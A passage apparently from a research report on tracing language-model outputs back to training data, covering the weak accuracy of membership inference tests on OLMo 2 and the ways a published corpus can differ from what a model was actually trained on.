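Researchers try to fill that gap with membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a given text. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it was trained on, but it also gives a high probability to predictable text. A fair test therefore has to compare texts that differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

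In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built such a test from OLMo 2's public training data. They matched texts from the corpus with outside texts that were as close as possible in quality, date and vocabulary. They also used infini-gram to exclude outside texts that shared too many 13-token sequences with the corpus. They then tried 18 methods on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

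The best methods had an AUC of only 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with the text's compressed size. The better methods averaged an AUC of 0.86 on curated mathematics problems and 0.62 on web pages, the source of most toxic text. The methods worked better on larger models, but the improvement nearly stopped between 13 and 32 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect them to work much better on a larger closed model.

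An AUC of 0.68 is especially weak when few candidate texts come from the training data. If the scores for seen and unseen texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 16% of seen ones. At that threshold, if one candidate text in a hundred were in the corpus, about 97% of the flagged texts would be false alarms.

Results also changed unpredictably, by as much as 0.42 in AUC, when the two sets of texts weren't carefully matched. A researcher who compares old forum posts with new ones could mistake a difference in age for evidence of training. Many of the methods need the probability of every token, which a closed service may not provide. Correctly guessing that a page was in the training data, like finding a verbatim match, wouldn't show that the page influenced an output.

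Researchers can check whether closed models behave like the open ones. The 102 models Parikh studied came from every major developer. In each of the 12 developer families with at least three models, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 55% to 74% of product categories. This result makes a similar cause plausible in closed models, but it doesn't establish that DPO sharpened the preference in a model whose checkpoints are secret.

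### When the published corpus isn't what the model saw

An open-data model's public files may differ from the data it was trained on. Repetition is the most common difference. The web pages that Shi and colleagues sampled from OLMo 2's training data occurred nine times each on average, while the academic papers occurred about once. A search tool that lists each page once would hide this repetition. *K2-V2* (2025) describes removing near-copies and then repeating chosen documents, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3.

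Deduplication can also change which page seems to be the source. When K2-V2's developers found near-copies, they preferred to keep recent documents over older ones. A researcher could therefore trace an insult to a page from 2023 even though it first appeared in a forum ten years earlier.

Some developers train a model on only part of a public dataset. Shi and colleagues couldn't use the 7-billion-parameter DCLM-Baseline model to test detection of web pages, because its developers didn't disclose which subset of the dataset of the same name they trained it on. A search of the full dataset could therefore find an exact match in text that wasn't in the model's training data.

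The opposite can happen if a publisher withdraws documents after training, for example because someone asks for private details to be removed. The model would still have learned from those documents, but later searches would not find them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Developers could make such gaps visible by publishing how many times the model trained on each document, along with a fingerprint of every document they later remove. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, so anyone who already had a copy of a withdrawn page could check whether it had been in the corpus without the developer publishing the page again.
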